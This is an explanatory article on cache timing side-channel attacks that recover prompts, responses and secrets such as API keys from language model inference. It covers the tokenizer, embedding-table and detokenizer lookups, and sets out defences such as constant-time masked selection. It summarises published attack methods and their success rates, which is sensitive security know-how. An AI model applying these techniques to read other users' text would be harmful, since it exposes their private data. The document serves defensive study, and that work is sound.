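# Constant-time access patterns and random decoy reads as defences against timing analysis of model inference

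## Caches, timing and the memory reads of a language model

A cache timing attack extracts information from a running program by measuring how long memory reads take. Processors keep recently used data in small, fast stores called caches, so one program can often work out what another on the same machine has just read by timing its own reads. The technique comes from cryptanalysis, where it targeted encryption software that looked up values in tables at positions that depended on the secret key. Large language models have the same weakness because they use table lookups to turn text into numbers and those numbers into vectors, and the text determines which table positions the program reads.

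A program's access pattern is the sequence of memory addresses it reads or writes. Encrypting the data at those addresses does not hide the pattern. One defence makes every lookup access memory in the same way whatever the text, as carefully written cryptographic code does. Another adds decoy reads of data that the computation does not need, in the hope that an observer cannot pick out the real one. How well either defence works depends on which of the model's reads depend on the text and what an observer can see of them.

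### Caches and what they give away

Main memory is slow compared with a processor, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in a hierarchy of caches: a small level-1 (L1) cache beside each core, a larger and slower L2, and an L3 or last-level cache that the cores usually share. All of these are much smaller than main memory, so new data constantly push out old. For example, the server used for the experiments in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) had 42 MB of last-level cache and 128 GB of main memory.

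Data move between memory and cache in fixed blocks, usually of 64 bytes, called cache lines. Reading one byte brings the whole line into the cache, where later reads can find it (a hit) until other data displace it. If the line is not in the cache (a miss), it has to be fetched from main memory. In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) measured about 100 processor cycles for a hit and 370 for a miss on their test machine. The gap varies with the hardware, and *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts it at an order of magnitude. Its exact size hardly matters as long as hits and misses can be told apart, and in the *Spill The Beans* calibration a single cut-off, at 200 cycles for instance, is enough to separate them.

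An operating system stops programs from reading each other's memory, but it usually does not stop them from competing for the same cache. In *Cache attacks and Countermeasures*, Osvik, Shamir and Tromer (2005) showed that an unprivileged program could exploit this competition to learn about another program's table lookups in AES, the standard encryption cipher. Memory protection, sandboxing and virtualisation did not prevent the attack.

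Flush+Reload, named after Yarom and Falkner's *Flush+Reload* (2013), is the more precise way to exploit a shared cache. It requires the observer and the victim (the program under observation) to share some physical memory. The observer evicts a line of that memory from the cache and later reads it. A fast read means that the victim used the line in the meantime, so the observer can locate the victim's accesses to within one cache line. Because the method uses the last-level cache, the observer does not need to run on the victim's core, and Yarom and Falkner also made it work between separate virtual machines.

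Operating systems create shared memory to save space. Some merge pages with identical contents (pages are the blocks, usually of 4 kB, in which the system hands out memory). Language models make sharing even easier. Gao and colleagues point out that current programs for running models locally typically map the weight file straight into memory instead of copying it, so any other program with permission to read that file can share the same physical copy.

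Prime+Probe does not require shared memory. It relies on programs competing for space in the cache, which can hold a given line only in a small group of slots called a cache set. An observer fills a set with its own data and later checks whether that data is still there. If some is gone, the victim or another program has read a line that belongs in the same set. This is weaker evidence than Flush+Reload provides, because many addresses share a set and unrelated activity also causes evictions. Irazoqui (2017), in *Cache Side Channel Attack Exploitability And Countermeasures*, rated the noise of Prime+Probe as high and that of Flush+Reload as low.

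Even Flush+Reload gives an observer a noisy record, with some false hits and some missed ones. Processors predict which cache lines a program will need next and fetch them early. Adiletta and Sunar saw hits scattered around the address that their test program was reading, which they attributed partly to this prefetching.

### One sentence through the model

Suppose a user sends a model the sentence "tiktoken is a fast BPE tokeniser", an example from *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting tokenizers. Tokenizers are programs that turn text into numbered units called tokens, and most widely used models do this by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The tokenizer splits the sentence into words and looks up each character of a word in a vocabulary table. It then looks up every adjacent pair in a second table, which lists the permitted merges in order of priority, and joins the pair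 with the highest priority. It repeats the lookup and merge until no pair can merge.

To tokenize "BPE" with the space before it, the tokenizer looks up four characters and then the pairs space-B, B-P and P-E. It merges the space with the B and the P with the E, which leaves two tokens. The characters determine the address of every read. The layout of the tables is random when the program starts but stays fixed afterwards, so an observer who has mapped it can translate addresses back into characters and pairs. The trace reveals which pair was merged only indirectly, through the pairs that the tokenizer looks up in the next round.

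The tokens then go to the embedding table, a matrix with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model fetches the row for each token and works with those numbers from then on. The rows normally lie one after another in memory, all of the same size, so that

address of a row = start of table + token number × row size.

Anyone who knows the table's starting address and row size can recover the token number from an observed address by subtracting the start, dividing by the row size and rounding down. Neither quantity is secret for the common models, whose file formats are public. In a model with 4,096 numbers per row at 2 bytes each, a row takes up 8,192 bytes. Token 1,000 therefore occupies bytes 8,192,000 to 8,200,191 of the table, which no other token shares.

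An embedding row of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each fills 128 cache lines, which makes the observer's task easier than in cryptography. An entry in the usual AES tables takes 4 bytes, so 16 entries share a line, and an observer who sees that line being read is left with 16 candidates. One line from the middle of an embedding row identifies the token exactly. Umar and colleagues give 768 to 8,192 numbers as the typical width for language models, and even the narrowest row, at 2 bytes per number, spans 24 lines. Compressing the 4,096-number row to half a byte per number would still leave about 32 lines. The uncompressed row is also as long as two 4 kB pages, so an observer who can see only which pages are read still learns the token.

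After the embedding come the layers that do most of the model's work: attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward networks, which process each position separately. Both consist mainly of multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights. Each output number is a sum of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

and a dense multiplication routine reads every weight w in a fixed order whatever the values of x. The text changes the numbers that the processor multiplies and leaves the addresses alone. Umar and colleagues came to the same conclusion about the normalisation steps and activation functions in between. The length of the prompt does show, since it determines how much work there is, and they made no attempt to hide it.

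Mathematically, the embedding lookup multiplies the table by a vector that is 1 at the token's number and 0 everywhere else. The zeros contribute nothing, so the program skips them and reads a single row. This skipping causes the leak, and similar leaks occur when engineers skip unneeded work in other layers. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) studied serving systems that leave out the weights of inactive neurons in the feed-forward layers. The saving is large, because in the models they profiled each neuron was active for only 1.48% to 25.65% of tokens on average. But which weights the system reads then depends on the text, and they reconstructed prompts and responses from those reads. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many parameter blocks called experts, the reads also depend on the text.

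The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. It typically uses the same weights as the embedding table, so a model may read one row of that table at the start of a step and all of it at the end. Only the first read reveals anything about the text. If the model always chooses the token with the highest score, the program reads the scores in a fixed order, from first to last, but the branch or write that occurs each time a new maximum is found can depend on the text. According to Umar and colleagues, removing that dependence takes less than 0.4% of total generation time. Choosing at random is more complicated, because programs often sort or truncate the scores first, and ordinary sorting code moves data according to their values.

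The detokenizer then looks up the chosen token's number in a table to get its text. The address it reads depends on the token, as the address of the embedding row did, so these memory reads expose the model's output as well as the prompt.

The new token also goes back into the model as input, so inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, which takes up much of the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first output token. In decode, the model produces its output one token at a time, and each step fetches one more row of the embedding table. Gao and colleagues found that prefill appears in a cache trace as a dense burst of hits whose order parallel processing has scrambled, while decode appears as a regular series of single hits in the order of the output. A defence must protect 256 lookups before a 256-token prompt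 can produce any output, but only one lookup per user in each decode step.

An observer on the central processor (CPU) can see only some of these reads. Tokenizers run on the CPU. According to Gao and colleagues, mainstream software for local models also keeps the embedding lookup there by default, even when a graphics processor (GPU) handles the other layers. Adiletta and Sunar detected embedding reads while inference ran on a GPU. They suspect, but have not established, that Nvidia's unified memory kept a synchronised copy of the embedding table accessible to the CPU's caches.

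### Who is watching

A co-located program runs on the same machine as the model, perhaps as an ordinary application on a laptop or inside another customer's virtual machine in a data centre. It needs no special privileges and does not have to query the model. Gao and colleagues imagine a harmless-looking app that the user has installed from a software store. Such a program can observe the model only through the shared cache, and its measurements are noisy.

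The operator of the machine is a stronger opponent. On an ordinary server, the operator can read the prompt from memory, so hiding addresses would be pointless. Hiding them can matter in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that encrypts and isolates a program's memory so that the operator cannot read it. Current server versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect whole virtual machines, and Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs offer similar protection. Meta runs AI features for WhatsApp, including message summaries, on a system of this kind, which it designed to keep the messages hidden from Meta itself.

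A TEE does not in general hide the access pattern, because the operator still manages the virtual machine's memory, decides when it runs and shares a cache with it. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that the operator of an Intel TDX machine can follow a protected program from page to page through a legitimate management interface, and can use cache timing to identify the single 64-byte lines it accesses. Chip makers do not promise to prevent this, so whoever writes the inference software has to. After reviewing the paper, AMD published a notice, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), which states that such techniques fall outside the threat model of SEV-SNP and that developers should use constant-time algorithms and avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets where appropriate.

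The deployment determines which lookups need protecting from the operator. Umar and colleagues assume that the user's device tokenizes the text and that the model runs on a CPU, so their main concern is the embedding table. Lee and colleagues put the tokenizer on the server and the model's weights in a protected GPU, whose memory they assume the operator cannot observe, so they only need to protect the lookups in the tokenizer and detokenizer. They also assume that the operator has physical access to the server, which Hornetz and colleagues rule out.

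A remote client can only send requests and measure how long the responses take. Adiletta and Sunar describe earlier attacks in which a client recovered private prompts because the server answered faster when it could reuse stored intermediate results for matching text. Other researchers inferred the number of output tokens from the response time, and used that number to infer details such as the target language of a translation. These attacks exploit how much work the server does, not which memory addresses it reads, so making every table lookup look alike would not change the delays. Defences that hide addresses are therefore relevant to attacks by a co-located program or by an operator targeting a TEE, but don't protect against a remote client.

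## What timing attacks on model inference have recovered

Researchers have reconstructed text from all three places where a program looks up a token: the tokenizer, the embedding table and the detokenizer. Some obtained a nearly exact list of the reads. Others could hardly ever tell which token a read belonged to, yet they still recovered the gist of most responses, because each word in a sentence helps predict the others. It is therefore hard to prevent recovery only by making the trace noisier.

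### Embedding rows in the processor's cache

Adiletta and Sunar ran llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for local inference, on a machine with an Intel Comet Lake server processor and an Nvidia 2070S graphics card. Their observer used Flush+Reload to check embedding rows in a loop. The length of the loop mattered a lot because a model reads so many weights for each token that an embedding row soon leaves the cache. An observer that checks only 50 rows gets back to each of them in time but misses every token that is not on its list, while checking thousands means it often reaches a row too late.

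The test on English text used a list of 1,000 common tokens from film dialogue and put questions from Quora to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The number of rows under observation ranged from 50 to 650. About 150 to 250 rows worked best, letting the observer catch up to 40% of the tokens in a single pass. The share of the meaning that leaked was probably smaller, since the most frequent tokens are mostly words like "and", "the" and "to".

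API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to online services, leaked more completely. The test keys were strings of random hexadecimal digits that a user had pasted into a prompt and the model then copied into its code. Such strings use only a small part of the vocabulary. Adiletta and Sunar calculated that the 250 most likely tokens cover 86% of a key on average. In their experiments, the observer recovered an average of 80–90% of a key from one exchange. Nearly every key contains at least one token outside those 250, so collecting a complete key took 15 exchanges with 250 rows under observation and nine with 400.

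Gao and colleagues monitored every row of the table on a desktop machine with an Intel Core i9-13900K and an Nvidia RTX 3060. At first, the processor's prefetching obscured the signal by producing 5.6 million false hits per second across 32,768 rows. They found a way around this, so prefetching is not a reliable natural defence.

Gao and colleagues corrected the remaining errors by using the timing of decoding. A model produces tokens at regular intervals, about 100 per second in one of their examples, while false hits occur at random moments. A gap of twice the usual length suggests that the observer missed a token, and a hit that comes too soon after the last one is probably false. They took ordinary text, deleted some tokens, inserted random ones at random times, and trained a language model to restore the original. They then used this model to reconstruct text from real traces. This suggests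 that decoy reads at random moments may be a weak defence, because they closely resemble the noise that the model learned to remove.

A prompt's tokens appear in the trace in scrambled order, so a second language model reordered them, using the recovered response as context. Neither language model needed training traces from the victim's machine.

Across five models, the reconstructed responses were on average 94.8% similar to the originals and the reconstructed prompts 82.7% similar, where similarity is 100% minus the proportion of characters that would have to change. Most of the accuracy in the responses came directly from the cache, because similarity fell by only 10.3% when Gao and colleagues left out the first language model and joined the observed tokens together. Long prompts were much harder to reconstruct. Similarity was 32% to 34% on a set of prompts that averaged 180 to 209 tokens,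 because the number of possible token orders grows quickly with length.

They also used another language model to score how closely the recovered texts matched the originals in meaning, and the responses reached 98.7% and the prompts 98.0%. The prompt score overstates how much the prompt's own trace reveals, because much of a prompt's meaning can be recovered from the response. In a separate test, they reconstructed prompts with and without the prompt trace, using the recovered responses in both cases. Without the trace, the meaning score fell from 96.9% to 91.5%, while character similarity fell from 76.2% to 55.2%. Answers tend to restate the question, so a defence that covers only prefill would hide the exact wording of a prompt but probably not its subject.

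The attack also worked against programs other than llama.cpp. In a smaller test of ten programs for running models locally, it succeeded against all ten when they ran on the CPU and against nine when they used a GPU.

### Traces too weak to identify a token

Both of these attacks rely on memory that the observer shares with the model. The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) works without shared data, targeting the detokenizer's table, which each running program copies into its own private memory. The observer runs on the same physical core as the victim, using a feature of many processors called simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two programs at once on each core. The two programs share the core's small L1 cache, and the observer uses Prime+Probe to see which parts of it the victim has used.

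Seeing which L1 cache set a lookup disturbed reveals very little about any one token. The cache has only 64 sets, and Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so even if each lookup disturbed exactly one set, a perfect observation would leave about 2,000 possible tokens. Real observations reveal less. When Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the token from a single trace, it was right less than 1% of the time.

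Weiss and colleagues improved the signal by measuring only in the few microseconds around each lookup. To find those moments, they used Flush+Reload on the tokenizer's program code. The table is private, but the code usually comes from a shared library, which the operating system keeps in memory once for all processes. Flush+Reload detected 97.66% of 1.2 million calls to the detokenizer, with no false alarms. They also tried measuring the last-level cache, which would have let the observer run on a different core, but it was too large to check in so short a time.

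They then sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar traces and trained a language model to translate a sequence of groups into text. They tested this on a laptop and a desktop with Intel processors, using two tokenizer libraries and two models, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3. They used another language model to judge whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original response. The reconstructions passed for 56% to 87% of full responses in general conversation, depending on the set-up, and for 78% to 93% of answers to medical questions.

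The translating model behind these percentages had an advantage because it had trained on text from the same collections that supplied the test responses. The judge accepted more of the medical answers than of the general conversation, but the medical answers scored lower on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The observer also first has to learn how the victim's table is laid out, which takes 250 specially designed requests to the same running server or about 7,650 ordinary ones. Sending them is easy on a personal computer where any local program can query the model, but would be harder on a server that authenticates its users.

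Reconstruction from context should also work much less well on random strings such as API keys, which have no grammar to help choose between 2,000 candidates. Adiletta and Sunar found keys easier to recover than English, but their observer could identify individual rows. With traces as weak as those from the detokenizer, English is probably easier, although Weiss and colleagues tested conversation, medical advice and program code rather than isolated secrets.

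Context also helps an attacker who can see only which memory pages a program accesses, as the operator of a trusted execution environment can. Earlier attacks on page accesses worked best when each page held a single item of interest, which is rare in real applications. Items that a program uses one after another tend to be related, so Jia, Wong and Khandelwal (2025), in *Found in Translation*, trained a network of a kind first used for machine translation to predict the sequence of items from the sequence of pages. Its average accuracy was between 71.7% and 99.9% on model inference services and semantic search applications.

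Packing many table entries into each page is therefore weak protection. It makes no difference to embedding rows longer than a page, but it matters for tokenizers, whose entries are small. For instance, the Llama 3.2 vocabulary in llama.cpp occupies 2,175 pages, with about 59 tokens on each.

### The operator of a protected machine

Hornetz and colleagues ran llama.cpp in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, on a Xeon 6736P server processor, and observed accesses to the tokenizer's vocabulary table from the host at a finer resolution than whole pages. The host can halt the virtual machine when it touches a chosen page and inspect the cache immediately. This removes most of the noise that affects an ordinary program, which has to catch cache lines before other activity displaces them.

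The tokenizer also exposes the same text several times, because it looks up many overlapping fragments as it merges characters into tokens. The trace usually includes one run of lookups that spells out the prompt in order, and Hornetz and colleagues used a small commercial language model to pick out that run. They tested 500 one-sentence questions and observed each only once. With the vocabulary of Llama 3.2, average character similarity was 91.5% and 287 prompts were recovered perfectly. With that of Gemma 3, the figures were 94.2% and 316.

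They did not use the language model for random-looking data. They put 500 invented personal profiles into prompts and counted an item as recovered only if it appeared word for word in the raw result. The attack recovered all three card details (number, expiry date and security code) in 79.2% of profiles with Llama 3.2 and 93.6% with Gemma 3. It recovered US Social Security numbers in 90.8% and 99.8% of profiles, respectively. A privileged observer can therefore recover both predictable prose and isolated secrets.

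The operator must first find the vocabulary table in the protected memory, which took about six hours in the unoptimised version. The table's location stays valid until the program restarts, and the accuracy tests assumed that this search had succeeded. Restarting the server often would force the operator to repeat the search, but Hornetz and colleagues also describe faster methods. Users would be unlikely to notice the observation itself, because tokenizing a question under surveillance took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 with Gemma 3. The attack targets only the tokenizer, so it would work just as well if the model ran on a GPU.

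| Attack | Observer | Lookups observed | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiletta and Sunar | Unprivileged program on the same CPU | Embedding table | Shared model pages; embedding reads visible in CPU caches |
| Gao and colleagues | Unprivileged program on the same CPU | Embedding table | Shared model pages; embedding lookup on the CPU |
| Weiss and colleagues | Unprivileged program on the same physical core | Detokenizer | SMT; shared library code; earlier access to the same running server |
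| Jia and colleagues | Operator's system software | Application data, by page | Control of the protected program's paging |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Operator's host software | Tokenizer | Control of the virtual machine's memory; ability to send it prompts; known vocabulary |

### Removing a condition instead of hiding the reads

Every attack in the table depends on something an administrator might be able to remove. Removing it would be simpler than rewriting the lookups, and is enough to stop some observers.

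The attacks on the embedding table need shared pages, and a program can avoid sharing by loading its own copy of the weights instead of mapping the model file. Gao and colleagues tested this in llama.cpp and found that loading became 17% slower and that memory use rose by nearly 32% when two or more copies of the program ran at once. They did not report the effect on generation speed, but there is no obvious reason for a private copy to slow it down.

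Private copies do not help if the operating system merges identical pages, so the administrator has to switch off merging as well. Adiletta and Sunar agree that this would remove the opportunity for attack, but say it is generally not recommended because it reduces performance. They give no figure for the loss. Gao and colleagues prefer to restrict sharing to a list of approved programs, which would keep the memory savings among trusted programs, but they note that current software for local models has no way to do this.

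Once the pages are private, a co-located program has to use Prime+Probe instead. This is considerably harder against an embedding table, because many rows map to each cache set and the observer does not know where the operating system has put them. Gao and colleagues left these problems for future work and suggested that a language model could resolve the ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues later did much the same for the detokenizer. Private weights do not affect the detokenizer attack. A private copy of the tokenizer library would weaken it by removing the observer's timing signal, but the lookups would still depend on the text.

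Cache partitioning is meant to prevent Prime+Probe attacks. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology lets system software reserve part of the last-level cache for particular programs, so that other programs cannot evict their data from it. Gao and colleagues write that it would also stop Flush+Reload, but this seems doubtful, because the technology limits where a program can place new lines and a program can still get a hit on a shared line anywhere in the cache. Partitioning is therefore better used with private pages than in place of them.

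Cache partitioning is also unavailable on most consumer processors, where people mainly run local models. Even on a server, it leaves the L1 cache undivided, so an observer on the same core can still monitor that cache. Switching off SMT would prevent this, but it would reduce performance by 25% to 35%, according to earlier work cited by Weiss and colleagues. Neither Adiletta and Sunar nor Gao and colleagues measured how much partitioning would slow an inference server. Other programs can't use the reserved part of the cache, so the effect on performance depends on what else the machine is doing.

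Storing the embedding table in GPU memory keeps the lookups out of the CPU's caches. Gao and colleagues' attack failed on only one GPU configuration, Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library that performs the embedding lookup on the GPU. A table of 128,256 rows, each with 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes, takes up about 1.05 GB of graphics memory, or roughly a twelfth of the memory on the card in their test machine. The table may already be there if the last layer uses the same weights and runs on the GPU.

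How much moving the embedding table to the GPU protects it depends on why Adiletta and Sunar could see embedding reads while a GPU ran the model. They suspect Nvidia's unified memory, in which case the move might not hide the table. But they used llama.cpp, which, like most local software, leaves the embedding lookup on the CPU by default. That would explain the cache hits without unified memory, and it fits the attack's failure against Transformers. If so, keeping the table in a separate graphics card's own memory does protect it from CPU cache attacks.

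That reasoning does not apply to chips on which the CPU and GPU share a cache. *SLAC* (2026) describes an attack on Apple silicon in which a program on the CPU detects the GPU's embedding lookups through the system-level cache they share. The attack recovers the text of responses and sensitive keywords from prompts. *SLAC* profiled only the 3,000 most frequent tokens, which covered over 95% of the tokens in its test prompts, and used a language model to choose between candidates. Separate graphics cards have their own caches, and Gao and colleagues mention existing attacks on these as a possible way to target the embedding table, though they did not try them. The tokenizer and detokenizer normally remain on the CPU wherever the table is stored.

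None of these remedies does much against the operator of a trusted execution environment, who controls how the cache is divided and can inspect L1 without SMT. The operator doesn't need shared pages either, because it can time its own attempts to access protected memory even though it cannot read the contents. Hornetz and colleagues suggest that a protected machine could monitor itself for an unusual number of page faults, and that chip makers could let it lock the pages it uses or make the operator's access attempts always look like cache misses. The only defence they tested was a tokenizer whose lookups all look alike, which the software's owner can adopt without waiting for new hardware.

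## What constant-time code requires

A tokenizer whose lookups all look alike is an example of constant-time code, which cryptographers developed to stop secret keys from leaking through timing. Despite the name, a constant-time program can take longer on one run than on another, as long as the secret does not influence the difference.

### The rules and the guarantee

Constant-time code never branches on secret data, uses it to choose a memory address, or passes it to an instruction whose duration depends on its operands.

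*VeCT* (Jiang and Zhang, USENIX Security 2026) cites an old version of the encryption library OpenSSL as an example of a forbidden branch. To raise a number to a secret power, the program checked the bits of the exponent and did an extra multiplication only when it found a 1, so the running time depended on the key. The usual fix is to compute both sides of the branch and keep only the result that applies.

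The embedding lookup breaks the rule against secret-dependent addresses, since the token number determines which row the program reads. Division is the standard example of an instruction whose duration varies with its inputs. Many processors are also slower at arithmetic on floating-point numbers extremely close to zero. Intel publishes guidance on which of its instructions take the same time for all values.

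Together the rules provide a guarantee that can be stated exactly. Suppose a program receives a public input p and a secret input s. Let T(p, s) be its trace, meaning the ordered list of the branches it takes, the addresses it accesses and the values it gives to variable-time instructions. The program is constant-time if

T(p, s) = T(p, s′) for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′.

If code is constant-time, an observer who records its whole trace without noise sees the same trace whatever the secret is. Repeating the measurement or using a language model to fill gaps from context does not help, because the trace contains no information about the secret. If a program makes random choices, its traces for any two secrets need only have the same probability distribution.

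Constant-time code leaves public information visible, so someone has to decide what counts as public. Prompt length usually does, since hiding it would mean padding every prompt to the same length. Response length is harder to handle because a model stops when it produces a special end token. The decision to stop is therefore a branch on secret data, and the program satisfies the definition only if the number of output tokens also counts as public. Umar and colleagues also leave request frequency and the model's architecture unprotected.

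### Selecting one entry out of four

Suppose a table T holds the numbers 10, 25, 7 and 12 at positions 0 to 3, one byte each, and the secret position s is 2. Ordinary indexing reads the single address "start of table + 2" and gets 7. With s = 3 the program would have read "start of table + 3", so the trace of addresses reveals s.

The constant-time version reads all four entries in order and combines each with a mask, a number whose bits are all 1 for the wanted entry and all 0 for the others. To make the mask without a branch, the program first computes d = i XOR s, where i is the current position. XOR (exclusive or) compares two numbers bit by bit, so d is 0 only if i equals s, and d - 1 is negative only in that case. Processors set the leftmost bit of a negative number to 1, and a single shift instruction can copy that bit into all the other positions to produce the mask.

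| Position i | Entry T[i] | d = i XOR s | Mask | T[i] AND mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00001010 (10) | 2 | 00000000 | 00000000 |
| 1 | 00011001 (25) | 3 | 00000000 | 00000000 |
| 2 | 00000111 (7) | 0 | 11111111 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001100 (12) | 1 | 00000000 | 00000000 |

Combining the last column with OR gives 00000111, which is 7. The program reads the same four addresses and executes the same instructions for every s. Only the register values differ, and the operations on them (XOR, subtraction, shift, AND and OR) take the same time for all values on ordinary processors.

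The method also works for an embedding row, because a mask works on any string of bits, including a floating-point number. It restores the multiplications by zero that an ordinary embedding lookup skips. It reads every entry instead of just one, which adds trivial work for four entries but considerable work for a table with 128,000 rows.

### How partly uniform code failed

Reading a whole table for each lookup is slow enough that cryptographers tried hard to avoid it. As the history of AES shows, most of their shortcuts made the accesses uniform in one respect but left them different in another.

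Fast AES software uses tables of 256 entries. In the first round, each position looked up in a table is a message byte XORed with a key byte, so anyone who knows the message and the position can calculate the key byte. Bernstein writes in *AES timing variability at a glance* that the cipher's designers and the officials who selected it as a standard claimed that such lookups could easily run in constant time.

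*Cache-timing attacks on AES* (Bernstein, 2004) describes recovering part of an AES key by timing whole encryptions on a 900 MHz Athlon. For each of the 16 byte positions in the message, Bernstein looked for the value that made encryption slowest. At three positions, XORing that value with the key byte almost always gave 135, so he could find the key byte by XORing the slowest value with 135. This yielded 24 of the key's 128 bits within minutes, though he had not tried to push AES's lookup tables out of the cache. *AES cache timing attack* (Bernstein, 2005) reports a stronger version that found 105 bits from timings and the remaining 23 by trying every combination.

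Those attacks used only the total running time. Osvik and colleagues also observed the cache, which let them recover the full key of an encrypted Linux disk partition from 800 writes and 65 milliseconds of measurements.

Loading the tables into the cache before encrypting, to make every lookup a hit, does not reliably prevent leaks. Bernstein pointed out that the program's own variables can push table entries out of the cache, and that the operating system may interrupt the program halfway through. Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009), in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, added that the processor keeps a hidden record of which lines it used recently, which can leak even when the whole table is cached. Preloading also offers little protection from an observer who watches during the encryption. Reloading the tables after every round would weaken the signal but not remove it.

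Smaller tables did not solve the problem either. When a single 1,024-byte table replaced the four main AES tables, one of the attacks needed about 3,400 times as much data, but Tromer and colleagues still considered it feasible. The change would barely hinder an observer who could take measurements between individual lookups.

Another possibility was to place each table in cache lines that all belong to the same set. Every lookup then disturbs the same set, so a simple Prime+Probe measurement cannot distinguish the lookups. But an attacker can arrange for all but one line of the table to be in the cache, then check whether the encryption slows down because the program needed the missing line.

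The most convincing shortcut was to read one entry from every cache line of the table at each lookup. If an observer can tell only which cache lines were read, this hides the lookup as well as reading every entry would. With the usual AES tables, it takes 16 reads per lookup instead of 256. OpenSSL adopted the approach for RSA, another encryption method, at Intel's suggestion. It slowed RSA very little because other calculations took up most of the time.

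Some processors also leak a read's position within a cache line. Bernstein explained in 2004 that the Athlon's L1 cache divides each 64-byte line into eight banks. The cache can usually perform two reads at once, but if both need the same bank in different lines, one may have to wait a cycle. Tromer and colleagues repeated the warning for the Athlon 64.

In 2016, Yarom, Genkin and Heninger's *CacheBleed* turned this small delay into an attack on OpenSSL's RSA code. The code used a layout called scatter-gather, which spreads each table entry over many cache lines so that reading any entry touches all the lines and the secret affects only the position within each line. On Intel's Sandy Bridge processors, Yarom and colleagues detected those positions from bank conflicts and recovered 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys after observing 16,000 decryptions or signatures.

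Scatter-gather never met the trace definition, because the addresses it reads depend on the secret. Its accesses looked uniform only when its designers rounded the addresses to whole cache lines, which assumed that the hardware would not reveal positions within a line. Jiang and Zhang report that bank conflicts have not appeared on recent processors, but they mention that false dependencies between reads and writes can also reveal these positions.

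For an embedding table, even uniform access at the level of cache lines requires a full scan, because each row fills many lines. A program that read one line from every row and then the rest of the row it needed would reveal which row that was. Scatter-gather could be used for tokenizer entries, which are small enough to share lines, but it would carry the same risk as it did in OpenSSL.

Two of the countermeasures listed by Tromer and colleagues stop memory accesses from depending on the secret: reading every table entry in a fixed order, and computing the values instead of looking them up. Computing them with plain logical operations made AES more than ten times slower. Bitslicing, which computes many encryptions side by side, brought the speed back to that of table-based code, but only when there were several independent blocks to encrypt. Bernstein went further and recommended abandoning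 ciphers that need tables to be fast. Language models can similarly either scan the whole embedding table or replace it with a calculation.

### What can undo correct source code

A programmer writes masked selection in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into processor instructions. The compiler must preserve the result of the calculation but not its trace. If it infers that a mask can only be all ones or all zeros, it may replace the masking with a branch that skips the unwanted entry, because that is often faster. The source code would still look correct. Jiang and Zhang cite two studies from 2025 alone on whether compiler optimisations break constant-time code. Developers therefore check the compiled program, hide the mask's origin from the optimiser or write the critical part directly in machine instructions.

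The processor can also add memory accesses that are not in the program. An ordinary prefetcher predicts future reads from the addresses of past ones, so it behaves the same way for two programs with the same address trace. Some Apple chips also have a prefetcher that examines the data itself and, if a value looks like an address, fetches whatever is stored there. GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, exploited this on Apple's M-series chips. The attacker chose inputs so that an intermediate value in a constant-time cryptographic program would look like an address only if a guess about the key was right. The attacker then checked the cache to see whether the fetch had happened. The attack recovered keys from several cryptographic programs, including OpenSSL's code for Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

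A full-table scan is less exposed to the prefetcher than the cryptographic programs were. It loads the same public weights in the same order for every token, so the prefetcher would encounter the same data each time. The selected row, however, depends on the token, and the program writes it back to memory for the next layer. It is not known whether an attacker could make part of a row look like a useful address, and constant-time source code does not rule this out.

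### Vector instructions and automatic rewriting

Programs that scan large tables use vector instructions, which process many numbers at once. Intel's AVX-512 instructions handle 64 bytes at a time, or one cache line. A packed load reads neighbouring numbers, while a gather collects numbers from separate positions. Packed stores and scatters are the corresponding writes. All four accept a mask that switches individual numbers on or off. Using these masks for masked selection may be unsafe because Intel does not document how they affect timing or the cache. A masked instruction might skip memory that it does not need and so reveal the mask.

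Jiang and Zhang tested this on two Intel processors, a Core i9-11900 and a Xeon Gold 5215. They ran each instruction 100,000 times for each choice of mask or positions and tested statistically for differences in running time, in which lines were in the cache afterwards, and in conflicts within a line. They used the results to set conditions for using the instructions safely.

| Instruction | When it is safe with secret data |
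|---|---|
| Packed load | With any mask |
| Packed store | If the mask switches on at least one number |
| Gather and scatter | If the mask switches on every number and the instruction touches the same cache lines whatever the secret |

These conditions exposed a flaw in Constantine, a tool that automatically rewrites programs to be constant-time. When the original program stored a value only if a secret condition was true, Constantine replaced the branch with a scatter that always ran, but with an all-zero mask if the condition was false. The scatter took about 10.3 times as long when the condition was true, and the cache state showed roughly where the value had been stored. Constantine's developers fixed the flaw after Jiang and Zhang reported it.

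The straightforward fix is to load the old contents of the table, change the one value, and write everything back. Jiang and Zhang's rewriter, also called VeCT, avoids the extra loads by reserving an unused slot in every cache line for harmless writes. It also combines several lookups in the same table into one pass.

On 29 benchmark programs, mostly ciphers, the repaired Constantine had an average overhead of 22.6 times the original running time with gathers and scatters, and 16.6 times with packed loads and stores. VeCT reduced these overheads by an average of 46.0% and 42.9%, to roughly 12 and 9.5 times. The results varied widely between programs. VeCT cut the overhead of one AES program by 98.9% because the program's lookups could share a pass through the table, but in one configuration it raised the overhead of a program that removes items from a heap (a partly sorted list) by 64.2%.

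Embedding lookups resemble the AES case because all the tokens in a prompt need rows from the same table. They only read the table, so the savings on stores do not apply. The overhead figures do not carry over, because they depend on the size of the tables and on how much other work each program does.
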